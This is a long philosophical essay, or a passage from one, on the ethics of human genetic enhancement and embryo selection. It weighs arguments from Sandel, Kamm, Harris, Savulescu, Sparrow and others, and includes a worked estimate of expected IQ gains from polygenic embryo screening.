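Ryan Anderson and Christopher Tollefsen develop that concern into a general account in *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* (The New Atlantis, 2008). They hold that people are rational animals and that certain basic goods fulfil them, including life and health, knowledge, the experience of beauty, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage, harmony within oneself, and harmony with whatever transcendent source of meaning there may be. These goods are basic because nobody needs a further reason to pursue them, whereas money and medicine are worth having only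 for what they make possible.

Anderson and Tollefsen ask whether producing an enhancement harms anyone, whether it deepens someone's share in a basic good without damaging others or offering an illusion, and whether it leaves people to act for themselves. Many enhancements pass these tests. Anderson and Tollefsen see no objection in principle to larger lungs, five or ten more healthy years in middle age, or a brain implant for using the internet. They would even allow a treatment that gave aspiring musicians perfect pitch, because the musicians would still have to make the music. So they could accept the good ear that the amateur musicians wanted for their daughter. But they would condemn how the parents obtained it, because they oppose IVF, which they think treats a child as a product. They also hold that a human person exists from conception, which rules out research that destroys embryos.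 Neither premise has much to do with enhancement, and most of their liberal opponents reject both.

The New Atlantis essay also rejects attempts to download friendship or virtue, since both require choices that nobody else can make for us. This is plausible for friendship. If a machine gave two strangers false memories of being friends, neither would have made any commitment to the other. But the essay opposes research into removing hostility genetically, except where the hostility comes from an unwilled disorder. That is harder to defend, because a man with a milder temper still has to decide how to treat his neighbour. Many people are born with mild tempers, and we don't usually consider their kindness fake because of it.

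Although Anderson and Tollefsen present their essay as a defence of human nature, their argument rests almost entirely on the basic goods. They identify these goods by reflecting on what is worth pursuing for its own sake, not by studying the species. They say that the human body could evolve a good deal without changing human nature, provided that people remained free and rational animals with the same basic goods. Most of these goods would suit an intelligent extraterrestrial just as well. Buchanan would have little reason to dispute this way of judging enhancements, since he also thinks that people can evaluate their own nature by an idea of what is good.

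### The good of a kind

Groll and Lott see a much closer connection between what a creature is and what is good for it. They agree with Buchanan that common traits may be good or bad, but argue that nobody can apply his definition without a further idea, which they call human form. His definition mentions mature human beings, and recognising maturity requires an account of how life goes for that kind of creature when nothing interrupts it. Maturity isn't simply what usually comes with age. Most mayflies die before they become adults, but the adult is still the mature mayfly. Birds near Chernobyl have unusually small brains, and they would still be stunted if radiation covered the earth and every bird were like them.

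Such an account is also a standard for judging individual creatures. If tigers have four legs, a tiger with three is missing one, but a hedgehog without wings isn't missing anything. Groll and Lott move from what makes a creature a good example of its kind to what is good *for* it. They argue that things benefit a creature by helping it live as its kind does, so a mountain stream is good for a salmon but bad for a baby. They conclude that if a trait belongs to the human form, that is some reason to keep it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

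Lewens had objected that nothing in biology justifies such standards. Groll and Lott answer that biologists couldn't identify what an animal is doing without them. Cell division, for instance, is reproduction in an amoeba but maintenance in a human body. This shows that biologists need to know what kind of creature they are studying, but it doesn't show that living as its kind does is always good for a creature.

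It is also unclear which traits belong to human form. Groll and Lott exclude the bias against outsiders, however common it is, because calling it a bias implies that something has gone wrong with people's judgment. They compare it to a heart defect that makes 90 per cent of adults take a nap at three o'clock, which would still be a defect. But not everything bad is a malfunction. Male lions that take over a pride often kill their predecessors' cubs, and zoologists regard this as normal behaviour for lions. If hostility to strangers helped our ancestors in a similar way, an accurate account of how human beings live would have to include it. To leave it out, Groll and Lott need a view about how people ought to treat strangers, which natural history can't provide. So they seem to need the independent idea of the good that Buchanan says people have.

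They think their theory gives enhancement modest support. A tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour would be better off because it would hunt better, and sharper eyesight might benefit people in the same way. They would also gladly remove weaknesses that serve no purpose. Grief may be different, because nobody can love without being open to loss, and no advance in genetics would change that. But this is a reason to keep the capacity for grief only because love is valuable, and love would matter as much to any other creature that could love.

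Groll and Lott do set a limit on radical change. They ask whether it would be good for a tiger to be able to do philosophy. Tigers as they are would get nothing out of it, and a creature that could do philosophy would no longer be a tiger, so it makes no sense to say the change would be good for the tiger. In the same way, they think, nobody can justify radically enhancing human beings by saying it would be good for us. This is a fair warning to an adult who hopes to become a vastly superior being and still be there to enjoy it. It doesn't settle whether people may create such beings from the start, because then no earlier individual has to survive the change.

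### How could anyone know the essence?

Groll and Lott deliberately don't say what human form contains. Heilinger (2014), in *Anthropological Arguments in the Ethical Debate about Human Enhancement*, also thinks that an idea of what it means to be human can be important in assessing enhancement. Anyone who uses such an idea has to work out what belongs in it, and biology won't settle that.

Goldin finds a method in the work of Nussbaum, even though Nussbaum is Kass's most effective critic. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed the capabilities approach, the idea that a just society enables its members to exercise basic human capabilities such as health, thought and living with others. She identifies the basic ones by looking at what people in different periods and cultures have counted as part of a fully human life. Societies may disagree about how to exercise a capability but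 agree that people should exercise it somehow. Goldin thinks this makes the method less vulnerable to prejudice than Kass's, which depends on how each person reacts to an imagined case.

Goldin's examples are tentative. Joining a hive mind like the Borg in *Star Trek* would end people's ability to think and choose for themselves. A drug that made someone immune to every unpleasant emotion would stunt their emotional life, while one that restored their emotional balance would be welcome. He has no objection to artificial limbs or to brain implants that treat speech disorders. A liberal with no concept of a human essence would reach much the same sensible conclusions, because losing the ability to choose is bad for the person who loses it.

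The method helps less in harder cases. Nussbaum sees no problem with prolonging life indefinitely, as long as the person is mentally fit and wants to go on. Goldin intuitively agrees with Kass, who thinks an immortal life would not be a human one, and he suggests that facing death gracefully might be the exercise of a basic capability. Surveying human history can't easily settle this disagreement, because all the people in it were mortal.

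Goldin also raises a problem that he admits he can't answer. Nearly everyone now regards choosing for oneself as fundamental to human life. But people might connect their brains to machines little by little, until a later generation lived as parts of a collective and no longer thought that individual choice mattered. If agreement determines which capabilities are basic, that generation would be right to leave choice off its list. Goldin hopes that political deliberation will prevent this. To explain why deliberation should prevent it, he would need a reason to value choosing for oneself that holds even if nobody in the collective agrees with it.

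## What is lost when talents and children are chosen instead of given?

Michael Sandel's complaint is about the parents who genetically edit their daughter, so he can grant that her life is going very well, whereas Habermas has to suspect that something is wrong with her life even if she is glad they edited her.

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) objects to the drive to master human nature and make it serve our purposes. He finds enhancement and sex selection troubling even when the usual objections are set aside. If poor families can't afford growth hormone for their short sons, the state could pay for it. Athletes with altered muscles would have an advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody calls that unfair. A clinic in Virginia sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex without discarding embryos, and it was unlikely to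 add to a surplus of boys because it accepted only parents who already had children and wanted to balance the family.

He also rejects the argument from autonomy, for two reasons. The first is much the same as Nagel and McCarthy's reply to Habermas, that a child nobody designed doesn't choose her genes either. The second is that a concern for children's autonomy can't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

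Sandel relies on the unease that remains after the usual objections are set aside, but unease can wear off. Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection*, a textbook reprint of part of the essay, quotes the critic William Saletan, who points out that people once thought it unsporting to have a coach. Sandel therefore has to say what people would lose if they got used to enhancement.

### Giftedness and the unbidden

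Sandel thinks people who chose their talents and children would lose their appreciation of "giftedness". Someone who has this appreciation recognises that her talents are not wholly her own doing, however hard she has worked at them, and that not everything in the world is open to any use she likes. Nobody disputes the claim about talents, but even Hauskeller (2011), who defends Sandel, admits in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* that the limit on use doesn't follow from it.

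Sandel compares two baseball players: Pete Rose, who had no great natural gifts and excelled through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. He asks whose use of drugs would disillusion us more. His argument points to DiMaggio's, because he thinks the point of sport is excellence, which is partly the display of gifts an athlete did nothing to earn. Some would say Rose's, because drugs are a short cut, but nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves a bigger contract than Michael Jordan for training harder.

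Sandel thinks parenthood teaches the same lesson. We choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we don't choose our children, so parents learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". But May thinks parents need both accepting love, which affirms the child, and transforming love, which seeks to improve her life. Sandel complains that ambitious parents now have too much of the transforming kind.

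Sandel's criticism therefore extends to parents who use no genetic technology. In Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*, the transcript of a debate with the molecular biologist Lee Silver, he criticises a Manhattan firm that charged $32,995 for two years of help with college admissions. He also notes that the average offensive lineman in the Super Bowl weighed 248 pounds in 1972 and 304 some thirty years later, largely because of eating. He thinks this degrades the game just as steroids do. Macmillan quotes the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, who says that opponents of genetic enhancement really object to a style of parenting. Sandel could accept that, but it would imply that a father who drills his son at tennis from the age of four may be a worse offender than a mother who selects an embryo for good memory and then lets the child do as she pleases.

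Sandel exempts medicine from his argument because he thinks healing honours nature by letting a child's natural capacities flourish. This exemption seems to need the kind of biological standard that Lewens, who has criticised Sandel's use of human nature, rejects. A tendency to go deaf at seventy is as natural as hearing. Hauskeller reports a related objection from Kass and Harris, who agree on little else. Nature's gifts include smallpox and cancer, so we can't decide whether to keep something by asking whether it was given.

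Sandel largely concedes this in the Pew Research Center debate. He says that he doesn't want to make nature inviolable, and that anyone who appeals to giftedness has to show, practice by practice, which human goods an intervention would damage. He would allow an edit against obesity for the sake of health, but not one for height that was really about prestige. This position is sensible, but it now rests mostly on an account of what is good for people, which liberals also have.

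### Humility and responsibility

Sandel predicts that a society which chose its children's traits would lose humility, limits on responsibility, and solidarity. He thinks parents learn humility by caring deeply about children whose traits they couldn't choose, which teaches them to live with surprises and restrain the urge to control. He expects them to carry this habit into the wider world, so a society without it would resemble "a gated community writ large".

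Parents who chose their children's genes would still often be surprised by them. The two amateur musicians selected for a good ear, and their daughter wants to be a vet. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, follows Buchanan in arguing that chance would remain even if parents could fix every gene, because surroundings also shape a child. Hauskeller replies that the question is whether people would still be inclined to appreciate what they don't control. That is a fair reply, since a father who has paid for a musical child may see her interest in animals as a defect. But ordinary parents are not reliably humble either. In the comments on harry b's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a blog post about Sandel's argument, one reader objects that families don't teach humility at all, because they are busy passing their advantages on to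 their children.

The prediction about responsibility is more convincing, because it needs no change in anyone's character. A coach today can blame a basketball player for being out of position, and Sandel imagines a future coach who blames him for being too short. He says players on some teams already criticised teammates who played without amphetamines for "playing naked". Parents would face the same kind of blame, because declining an edit becomes a decision too, as Habermas also saw.

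More responsibility isn't always a loss. The measles vaccine made parents responsible for protecting their children from the disease, but few would give up the vaccine to escape that responsibility. The added responsibility is a loss when a trait is valuable mainly because other people lack it. As some children get taller, the rest become shorter by comparison, so other parents may have to pay just to maintain their son's relative height.

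### Solidarity as a kind of insurance

Sandel explains the threat to solidarity by comparing it with insurance. People buy health insurance because they don't know who will fall ill, and the healthy end up paying for the sick without having to feel generous. If genetic tests could predict everyone's medical future, people with good prospects would leave the pool. Premiums would rise for those who remained, and the healthiest of them would then have a reason to leave too.

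Sandel thinks that sharing between rich and poor depends on a similar uncertainty about luck. Because the successful got their talents from a genetic lottery, he argues, they can't claim to deserve everything the market pays for those talents, and they owe something to the least successful. If people chose their talents, the successful would find it easier to think of themselves as self-made. They would come to see those at the bottom as unfit rather than unlucky.

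The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks. The pool breaks up because people know their genes, whether or not anyone chose them, and a government can prevent this by requiring everyone to join. Sandel accepts that insurance only imitates solidarity, so his case depends on how choosing talents would affect people's views of one another.

Most enhanced people would be wrong to think of themselves as self-made. The musicians' daughter didn't choose her musical ear. She was lucky to have parents who could pay for it, just as she would have been lucky to inherit it, and a girl whose parents couldn't pay was unlucky. The reason for the lucky to share with the unlucky therefore still applies fully to anyone whose parents enhanced her as an embryo. It is weaker only for adults who enhance themselves, and Kurtulmuş points out that even two people with equal endowments may fare differently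 because of events neither controls.

People can still believe they are self-made when they aren't. Heirs sometimes talk as if they had earned their fortunes, and genetic design might encourage more of this. But the natural lottery hasn't prevented that belief. Theos (2020) notes that Sandel returns to these arguments at length in *The Tyranny of Merit*, his book about how merit has come to dominate moral life. This has happened in a society where almost nobody is genetically designed.

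Sandel's mechanism seems most likely to affect who pays for disability. Suppose a safe, free edit would have prevented a child's condition and her parents refused it. Some taxpayers would ask why they should pay for her care. Making the child bear the cost would be unjust, since she refused nothing, but voters might do it anyway. This danger is real, but it comes from holding parents responsible for a choice, and it would arise even if nobody ever edited an embryo for talent. Guaranteeing the child's care would remedy it.

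### Does a desire for mastery make enhancement wrong?

The American philosopher Frances Kamm is Sandel's most thorough critic. In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, Kamm (2006) asks whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and, if it does, whether that could make enhancement impermissible. As Kurtulmuş explains, Kamm distinguishes wanting mastery as a means from wanting it for its own sake. Parents who want control over an embryo's genes so that their daughter can enjoy music want it as a means. They value music and their daughter's enjoyment, which are both outside their own will, so Sandel is wrong to say that mastery leaves people with nothing outside their will to affirm. Someone who wants control for its own sake may also want other things, and be delighted by good fortune she did not bring about.

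Kamm then imagines a scientist whose only goal in life is mastery over nature, and who is working on a cure for congenital blindness. He isn't admirable, but his research is certainly permissible. So an act isn't wrong just because it is done purely from a desire for mastery.

A similar argument applies to parental love. Couples hope for a healthy baby and usually love the one they have, healthy or not. Parents who choose an embryo for musical talent could love a daughter who turns out tone-deaf. Some wouldn't, but some parents already fail children who disappoint them, and they deserve blame for that failure, whether or not they chose the embryo.

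Sandel answered Kamm in his 2007 book. According to Kurtulmuş, Sandel denied claiming that everyone who uses enhancement wants mastery, or that the motive is a sin no good result could outweigh. He said his concern was with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". On this view, a practice can express and strengthen a culture's drive to mastery whatever the individuals in it want. Hauskeller goes further, reading Sandel as calling enhancement unwise, not immoral. On this reading, enhancement harms the enhancers, who become poorer in spirit but not wicked.

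This deals with the scientist, but only by replacing a claim about right and wrong with a claim about how a way of life affects people. Kurtulmuş observes that an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits can include such effects, provided the harms include damage to things like unconditional love. Sandel doesn't want to argue that way, and he offers little evidence of how large the damage would be.

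Kamm also gives a practical answer about solidarity, which Hauskeller quotes from a later version of her paper. She argues that if many people improve themselves or others, fewer will be badly off and need help. Hauskeller objects that solidarity is part of what makes life worth living, so a world of self-sufficient people would be lonely. It might be, but nobody should keep people badly off so that others can enjoy helping them. And a woman with an edited memory won't be self-sufficient, because she will still fall ill, grow old and want company.

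### Can there be a gift without a giver?

At the Pew Research Center debate, the political theorist Bill Galston asked Sandel whether a gift must have a giver. Silver thought it must. Sandel left the matter open and named God, nature and chance as possible sources of an ethic of giftedness. Commonweal's *Public Philosophy*, a review of another of Sandel's books, raises the same question on behalf of the millions of North Americans who think they can be moral without being believers.

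Hauskeller answers that people are often grateful to nobody in particular for things such as being alive or having healthy children. He distinguishes what is merely given from a gift, which must be good and which nobody can earn or demand. Cancer is given but isn't normally a gift, so Kass and Harris's criticism doesn't apply to gifts. A gift also obliges the recipient to look after it and perhaps to give something in return, though not necessarily to the giver. He says many blood donors give to strangers because they feel they have received a great deal.

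Hauskeller is persuasive about gratitude, but gratitude without a giver doesn't limit what people may do with their good fortune. If an aunt knits her niece a coat, the niece may hurt her by having it altered. If the niece got the coat by pure luck, she can be glad of it, take good care of it and still have the sleeves lengthened. A secular version of Sandel's view can give people a reason to be modest about their talents and generous with what they earn from them, but not a reason to leave those talents unaltered.

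Rawls accepted one half of this without the other. He favoured sharing the benefits and burdens of the genetic lottery, but, as Sandel himself reports, he also thought people would want the best genetic endowment for their descendants. To rule that out, Sandel needs either a God who opposes it or a nature with purposes of its own. He comes close to admitting this in an early paper, *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (Sandel, 2002), which ends by suggesting that we may have to choose between getting over our unease and finding a way to "the re-enchantment of nature". Religion wouldn't settle the question on its own, either. As Sandel told his Washington audience, the Puritans believed people had a vocation to transform the world.

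### Changing oneself to fit the world

The 2002 paper also describes hens altered so that they no longer want to roam. They are content in battery cages, suffer less and lay more eggs. Sandel thinks that if this troubles us, it must be because even animal life is a gift we may not master without limit. A simpler explanation is that the farmer should have changed the cages rather than the hens.

Sandel makes a version of this point about humans in his reply to Kamm. Kurtulmuş quotes him as calling the alteration of our nature "the deepest form of disempowerment", because it means changing ourselves to fit the world when we could change the world. This seems right about a boy who takes growth hormone because his classmates tease him, but wrong about a pianist who takes a drug for stage fright, since she is changing herself to do what she has always wanted.

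Kurtulmuş thinks Kamm has refuted Sandel's claim that enhancement is wrong, but he finds something worth saving in this remark. He begins with Philip Bricker's account, on which prudence means satisfying as many of one's preferences as possible, by changing either the world or the preferences. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would leave someone wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would make his life as a whole more satisfying. Bricker's account implies that this person should take the pill, which Kurtulmuş regards as absurd. He argues that being a particular person involves having some commitments one won't trade away. Someone who would trade any commitment at all for more satisfaction would be what Rawls called a "bare person", so no one can be willing to change in just any way and still have an identity as a person.

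Kurtulmuş argues that people can have reason to refuse some enhancements. A father, for example, might worry that a pill raising his IQ beyond the human range would make number theory more absorbing than playing with his daughter. Kurtulmuş doesn't say that taking the pill would be immoral, and he expects different people to have reason to refuse different enhancements. He also reworks the argument that enhancement could weaken solidarity. People share with those they identify with, so they might share less if enhancements removed common experiences or vulnerabilities. And a person with no fixed commitments couldn't be relied on to share anyone's fate.

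The argument is sound, but it does not count against most enhancement. Few people would accept any change whatever to themselves, and larger lungs hardly threaten a commitment. Kurtulmuş also acknowledges that the argument does not apply to altering future generations, because it depends on people already having identities. An embryo has no commitments to lose. He therefore rescues only a warning to adults, although Sandel thought openness to the unbidden mattered most in parenthood.

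### A matter for the law?

Sandel is wary of bans. When a member of the Pew Research Center audience asked what he would regulate, he said he had no worked-out list. He would probably discourage parents from choosing a child's sex as consumers, though he didn't know how. He considered purely cosmetic surgery a small vice and would keep it legal. He might tax it to pay for reconstructive surgery, but he wasn't sure he supported even the tax.

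Sandel's argument doesn't justify anything much stronger. Kamm's example of the scientist shows that an act can be permissible even when the attitude behind it is bad, and a law against the attitude would be hard to apply. The moderator, E. J. Dionne, asked about a father who secretly wants a basketball player but tells the authorities that tall people are healthier. Sandel replied that we often have to separate politicians' real motives from their stated ones. But voters can argue about a politician's motives in public, while applying that test to parents would require officials to question couples about their hopes for a child.

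A state would have better grounds to act if choosing traits made parents reject children who disappointed them. Liberals would recognize that as a harm to children. It would still have to be weighed against how enhancement benefits them. Douglas notes that Sandel doesn't attempt this, since he rests his case almost entirely on the attitude of mastery. Someone can share Sandel's distaste for that attitude, think less of the couple for having it, and still conclude that they should be free to go ahead.

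Sandel tentatively suggested that a state might let sperm banks operate but forbid them to advertise the eugenic features of what they sell. A similar rule for embryo tests would remove Nucleus's "best baby" posters from the New York subway while still letting parents order the tests.

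## What do the liberal critics put in place of the species?

Sandel would let parents order embryo tests, though he might think less of them for it. Savulescu thinks that parents who can choose between embryos have a moral reason to choose the one with the best prospects, and Harris thinks that enhancing people is a duty. Buchanan doesn't recognise a general duty to enhance, and asks which enhancements are worth having and who would get them. Savulescu, Harris and Buchanan agree that persons and how their lives go matter morally, and that belonging to the human species does not matter in itself.

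### Persons instead of the species

Dismissing a Neanderthal who begged for her life would be monstrous. Personists think this is because of her capacities, and that our own moral standing rests on the same capacities.

They differ over which capacities these are. Harris has long defined a person as a being that can value its own existence, while Buchanan's criterion is the ability to act on reasons and answer for one's actions. Savulescu, in *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, a 2006 handbook chapter, picks out the capacity to judge what one ought to do and to act on that judgment. He also uses this capacity to reply to people who call enhancement contrary to human nature. If reason is what is fundamental about us, he argues, people express their nature when they reason about how to improve their lives. A personist doesn't need this reply, because personists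 would consider an improvement just as good if it expressed nothing human.

Personism has more trouble with babies. A newborn can't value her own existence or be held responsible for anything, so a personist who keeps to the definition has to say that her claim to life isn't yet the same as an adult's. He can still argue for protecting her because she can suffer, because her parents love her, and because letting officials test people for personhood would be dangerous. But most people think a baby nobody loved would have a full claim to life too. Fukuyama appealed to the species partly to explain that conviction. His appeal didn't succeed, but personism doesn't explain the conviction either.

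### Harris's duty to enhance

In *Getting better all the time*, an article about his book *Enhancing Evolution*, Harris derives a duty to enhance from the duties to do good and not to do harm, which most people already accept. He gives the example of David Baltimore's laboratory at Caltech, which was trying to engineer cells that resist HIV and cancer. Such resistance goes beyond what is typical of the species, so providing it counts as enhancement. Habermas fears that an edited child would be subject to someone else's arbitrary will. Harris asks whether people who died of cancer because their elders had refused them this protection wouldn't have a better claim to that complaint. They couldn't consent to going without it, just as a baby can't consent to a vaccination.

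Much depends on what Harris means by enhancement. *Enhancing Evolution* deliberately uses the word to cover therapy as well, according to *Embrace the path to perfection*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* quotes a 2007 article in which he and Sarah Chan define enhancement as "any intervention which increases our general capabilities for human flourishing". On that definition, the duty to enhance follows almost immediately, because only interventions that do people good count as enhancements. But the duty then gives the two amateur musicians little guidance, because they would first have to know whether a good ear would make their daughter's life better, which is most of what they wanted to find out.

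A review published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, objects that the duty to enhance has no limit. Echolocation, the ability bats have to find their way by echoes, would improve a human life at least slightly, so parents would have to give it to their children, along with any number of other abilities. Harris could answer that a duty to do good has never required anyone to do every good thing, and that people who give to one charity don't wrong all the others. The duty not to harm leaves less choice, since nobody may pick which people to avoid injuring. So it matters which duty parents breach when they fail to enhance a child. *To Fail to Enhance is to Disable* treats withholding certain health advantages as a harm. That is plausible for resistance to cancer, since a child without it may lose decades of life, but hard to believe for echolocation.

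### Procreative beneficence

Savulescu first stated his principle in 2001. He argued that couples or single people having a child should use the relevant information available to select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. In his simplest example, a couple has two healthy-looking embryos that differ only in that one has a genetic predisposition to asthma. He thinks the couple should obviously implant the one without it.

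Savulescu and Kahane (2009) present a later version of the principle in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*. They speak of "a significant moral reason" to select the child with the most expected well-being, and other reasons can outweigh it. Savulescu included the usual qualification, "other things being equal", when he explained the principle to a journalist with the example of ten embryos in Motherboard's *Bioethicist Julian Savulescu Argues for Engineering Babies That Will Have an Easy Life*. Often other things aren't equal, because the test may cost too much, another round of treatment may endanger the mother, or the choice may harm somebody else.

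Savulescu accepts that, even under this principle, a liberal state may advise and persuade parents but not coerce them. He would allow parents to choose an intervention only if it is safe, harms nobody else, respects distributive justice, rests on a plausible idea of what is good for the child, and leaves her able to become autonomous with a reasonable range of lives open to her. The last two conditions don't apply to adults who enhance themselves, so parents have less freedom to enhance their children than to enhance themselves.

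Savulescu offers three arguments that enhancement is more than permissible. One compares two families. The Neglectful Parents have a brilliant child who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant. They don't bother to provide it, and he becomes ordinary. The Lazy Parents have an ordinary child whom the same supplement would make brilliant, and they don't bother either. Both families end up with an ordinary child who could have been brilliant, and Savulescu thinks both did equal wrong. Many people will feel that the first child lost something he had, while the second didn't. Even so, it would be odd to say the Lazy Parents did nothing wrong, given how little the supplement would have cost them.

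His argument from consistency is that upbringing also alters biology. Young rats with attentive mothers showed changes in the chemical markers on their DNA, which they passed on to their own offspring. Someone who has learnt to ride a bicycle may never be able to unlearn it, so Habermas can't distinguish genes from upbringing simply by saying that genetic edits are irreversible.

The remaining argument is that if health matters because it helps people live well, there is the same kind of reason to provide anything else that helps as much. Savulescu describes a woman who blushed so badly in company that she lived like a hermit until a surgeon cut the nerves to her face. The operation did more for her than curing many diseases would have.

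### A better child, but nobody better off

The story of the Lazy Parents is about one child, who would have been cleverer if they had fed him differently. Embryo selection, by contrast, determines which child will exist. Suppose one of the couple's embryos would become Nora, who would have asthma, and the other would become Edith, who wouldn't. If they implant Nora's embryo, she can't complain that they should have chosen the other one, because then she would never have existed. Provided her life is worth living, their choice hasn't made her worse off. It hasn't made Edith worse off either, because she never existed. Yet most people think the couple had a reason to choose Edith.

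This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a government that could afford only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition and treat it, so that a thousand children a year were born without a disability they would otherwise have had. The second would warn women with a different, temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that a thousand healthy children were born each year instead of a thousand different children with the same disability. Only the first would benefit any particular child. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

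Procreative beneficence needs a conclusion like his. Savulescu writes that parents who fail to improve their children's musical capacities wrong them. That might be true if the amateur musicians had left their embryo unedited, since the edit would have benefited the same girl, but it can't be true of parents who merely implant a different embryo, because they have deprived no child of anything. A reason to select has to be a reason to bring about better lives, whoever lives them. Such a reason seems strong when one embryo would become a child in constant pain. It is much weaker when both children would be happy and one slightly happier, and Parfit's example doesn't show otherwise.

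The non-identity problem also helps explain how someone can believe in a duty to select without wanting a law to enforce it. If the state may interfere only to prevent harm to others, and selecting the "wrong" embryo harms no child, the state has no ground to interfere on the child's behalf. This defence doesn't cover editing, because parents who refuse a safe edit leave a particular child worse off than she would have been. A state that acts against parents who refuse their child medicine might act against these parents too. Anyone who wants to keep the law out of editing needs another argument, such as the importance of letting people have and raise children without interference.

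### What the principle asks of parents today

Suppose a couple in IVF treatment have ten embryos fit to implant and a polygenic score for intelligence. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the expected gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo, compared with one picked at random, is about

m(n) × √(R²/2) × σ

Here n is the number of embryos, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which is 1.54 for ten draws. σ is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for, and the formula halves it because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents.

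A score that accounted for 5 per cent of the variation would give a gain of about 3.65 points. Nucleus claims about 19 per cent, which would give a gain of 1.54 × √0.095 × 15, or about 7.1 points. With five embryos instead of ten, that gain would fall to about 5.4 points, and with three, to about 3.9. By the same formula, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos is about 14.2 points, almost the same as the 14.3 in the company's publicity. The advertised gap therefore seems to follow from the claimed accuracy, so it isn't separate evidence that the test works.

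All these figures assume that the chosen embryo implants and comes to term, and that the score predicts as well in this family as in the people the company tested it on. Scores often predict less well for people of different ancestry. The seven-point gain is also an average. Even if the company is right, its score leaves about four-fifths of the variation between siblings unexplained, so the couple could easily implant the top embryo and have a child less clever than one of the others would have been.

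No child gains the seven points, because a different embryo would have been a different child. The principle also requires parents to compare well-being, which IQ points don't measure. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ may have a higher risk of diabetes or depression. If two scores are unrelated, then in a batch of ten, the same embryo will rank first on both only one time in ten. Parents who care about several things will usually have to give up some of the gain in each.

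So in practice, procreative beneficence requires little of anyone when it comes to intelligence. A couple already having IVF would have to weigh a small and uncertain benefit against the price of a test that the ASRM thinks clinics shouldn't offer. A fertile couple would also have to pay for IVF and go through the hormone injections and surgery it involves. The principle requires much more of parents who both carry the Tay-Sachs mutation, because a reliable test can prevent a short and terrible life. But those parents have good reason to use the test even without the principle.

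### Is it a new eugenics?

The tests may get better, and in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that Harris and Savulescu would then be committed to something close to what they disown. He argues that a duty to enhance, if there is one, has far more radical implications than they admit, but he doesn't try to show that no such duty exists.

Sparrow argues that if parents should have the child with the best prospects, then in any given environment there will nearly always be one best set of genes, and all parents should want it. They might even have to implant a stranger's embryo instead of their own. The best genes would also depend on local prejudice. In a sexist society boys have better prospects than girls, and in a racist one children with the dominant group's skin colour have better prospects than others. He concludes that in much of Europe,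 North America and Australia, parents would have to choose tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes.

According to Sparrow, Savulescu answers that people should respond to injustice by changing society. Sparrow thinks this answer reveals a likeness to the old eugenicists, who sacrificed the well-being of individuals for social goals. But embryo selection doesn't sacrifice anyone's well-being. A dark-skinned girl whose parents ignored skin colour hasn't lost the easier life of a pale boy, since she could never have been him. Her parents may also have refused to select by colour out of respect for people who look like her, which isn't an attempt to improve the population. In an earlier article, Sparrow objects that Savulescu's argument would make parents complicit in racism and homophobia. Savulescu can agree that complicity is a reason against such choices, since his principle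 holds only other things being equal. But the principle gives parents less guidance the more often other reasons override it.

Sparrow's remaining charge concerns how parents might be pressed to select. If parents do wrong by not selecting, other people could at least criticise them, and governments could pay for advertising or reward those who comply. Early twentieth-century eugenics societies similarly urged couples to have "fitter families". Savulescu, who allows persuasion, could object to their prejudices and bad science but not to campaigning as such. The lack of a victim would not always rule out coercion either. Environmental laws punish polluters to protect future generations, even though pollution policy also affects which people will be born. In a welfare state, unenhanced children might cost other taxpayers money. If a gene gave partial resistance to an epidemic disease, parents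 who declined it would endanger other people's children, much as parents who refuse vaccines do.

These are good examples, but none of them comes close to justifying compulsory selection. The state can stop a factory from polluting a river without interfering with the owner's body, but to enforce the choice of an embryo it must decide what a doctor puts into a woman's womb. Parents also impose costs on taxpayers by having a fifth child, or by having one late in life, and liberal states let them. Sparrow's argument is stronger for milder pressure, such as a tax penalty. If reproductive freedom is valuable only because it makes people better off, a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh it. Savulescu and Kahane deny that their principle depends on weighing everything by its consequences. Sparrow doesn't believe them, but they could still add that people have a right to decide such things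 for themselves.

Sparrow (2011) makes a sharper complaint about Harris in *Fear of a female planet*, a reply to a commentary in which, he says, Harris decided what parents owe by asking what would enhance "society" or "the species". If that is a fair account of the commentary, Harris gave the species moral weight after all. Someone who thinks that only persons matter can care about how parents' choices affect other people, but can't count the improvement of the species as a further benefit.

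### Advantages that cancel out

Sparrow worries less about religious conservatives stopping parents from enhancing their children than about the market forcing parents to do it. Once other parents enhance their children, he thinks, a couple may have no real choice, because an unenhanced child couldn't compete. Yet an advantage such as height would disappear if everyone had it, and taller people would use more resources. Savulescu replies that an intervention that doesn't improve anyone's well-being isn't an enhancement. He adds that intelligence differs from height because it also helps people understand themselves and manage their lives, whatever their rivals can do.

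That is right about intelligence, but it doesn't solve the problem of height. Procreative beneficence applies to each couple separately, and whatever other couples do, a taller son may have better prospects than a shorter one. Spectators at a football match are in the same position when those in front stand up. Each sees better by standing than by staying seated, but nobody sees better than if everyone had sat down. The "other things being equal" clause gives a couple a reason to hold back, but no assurance that others will.

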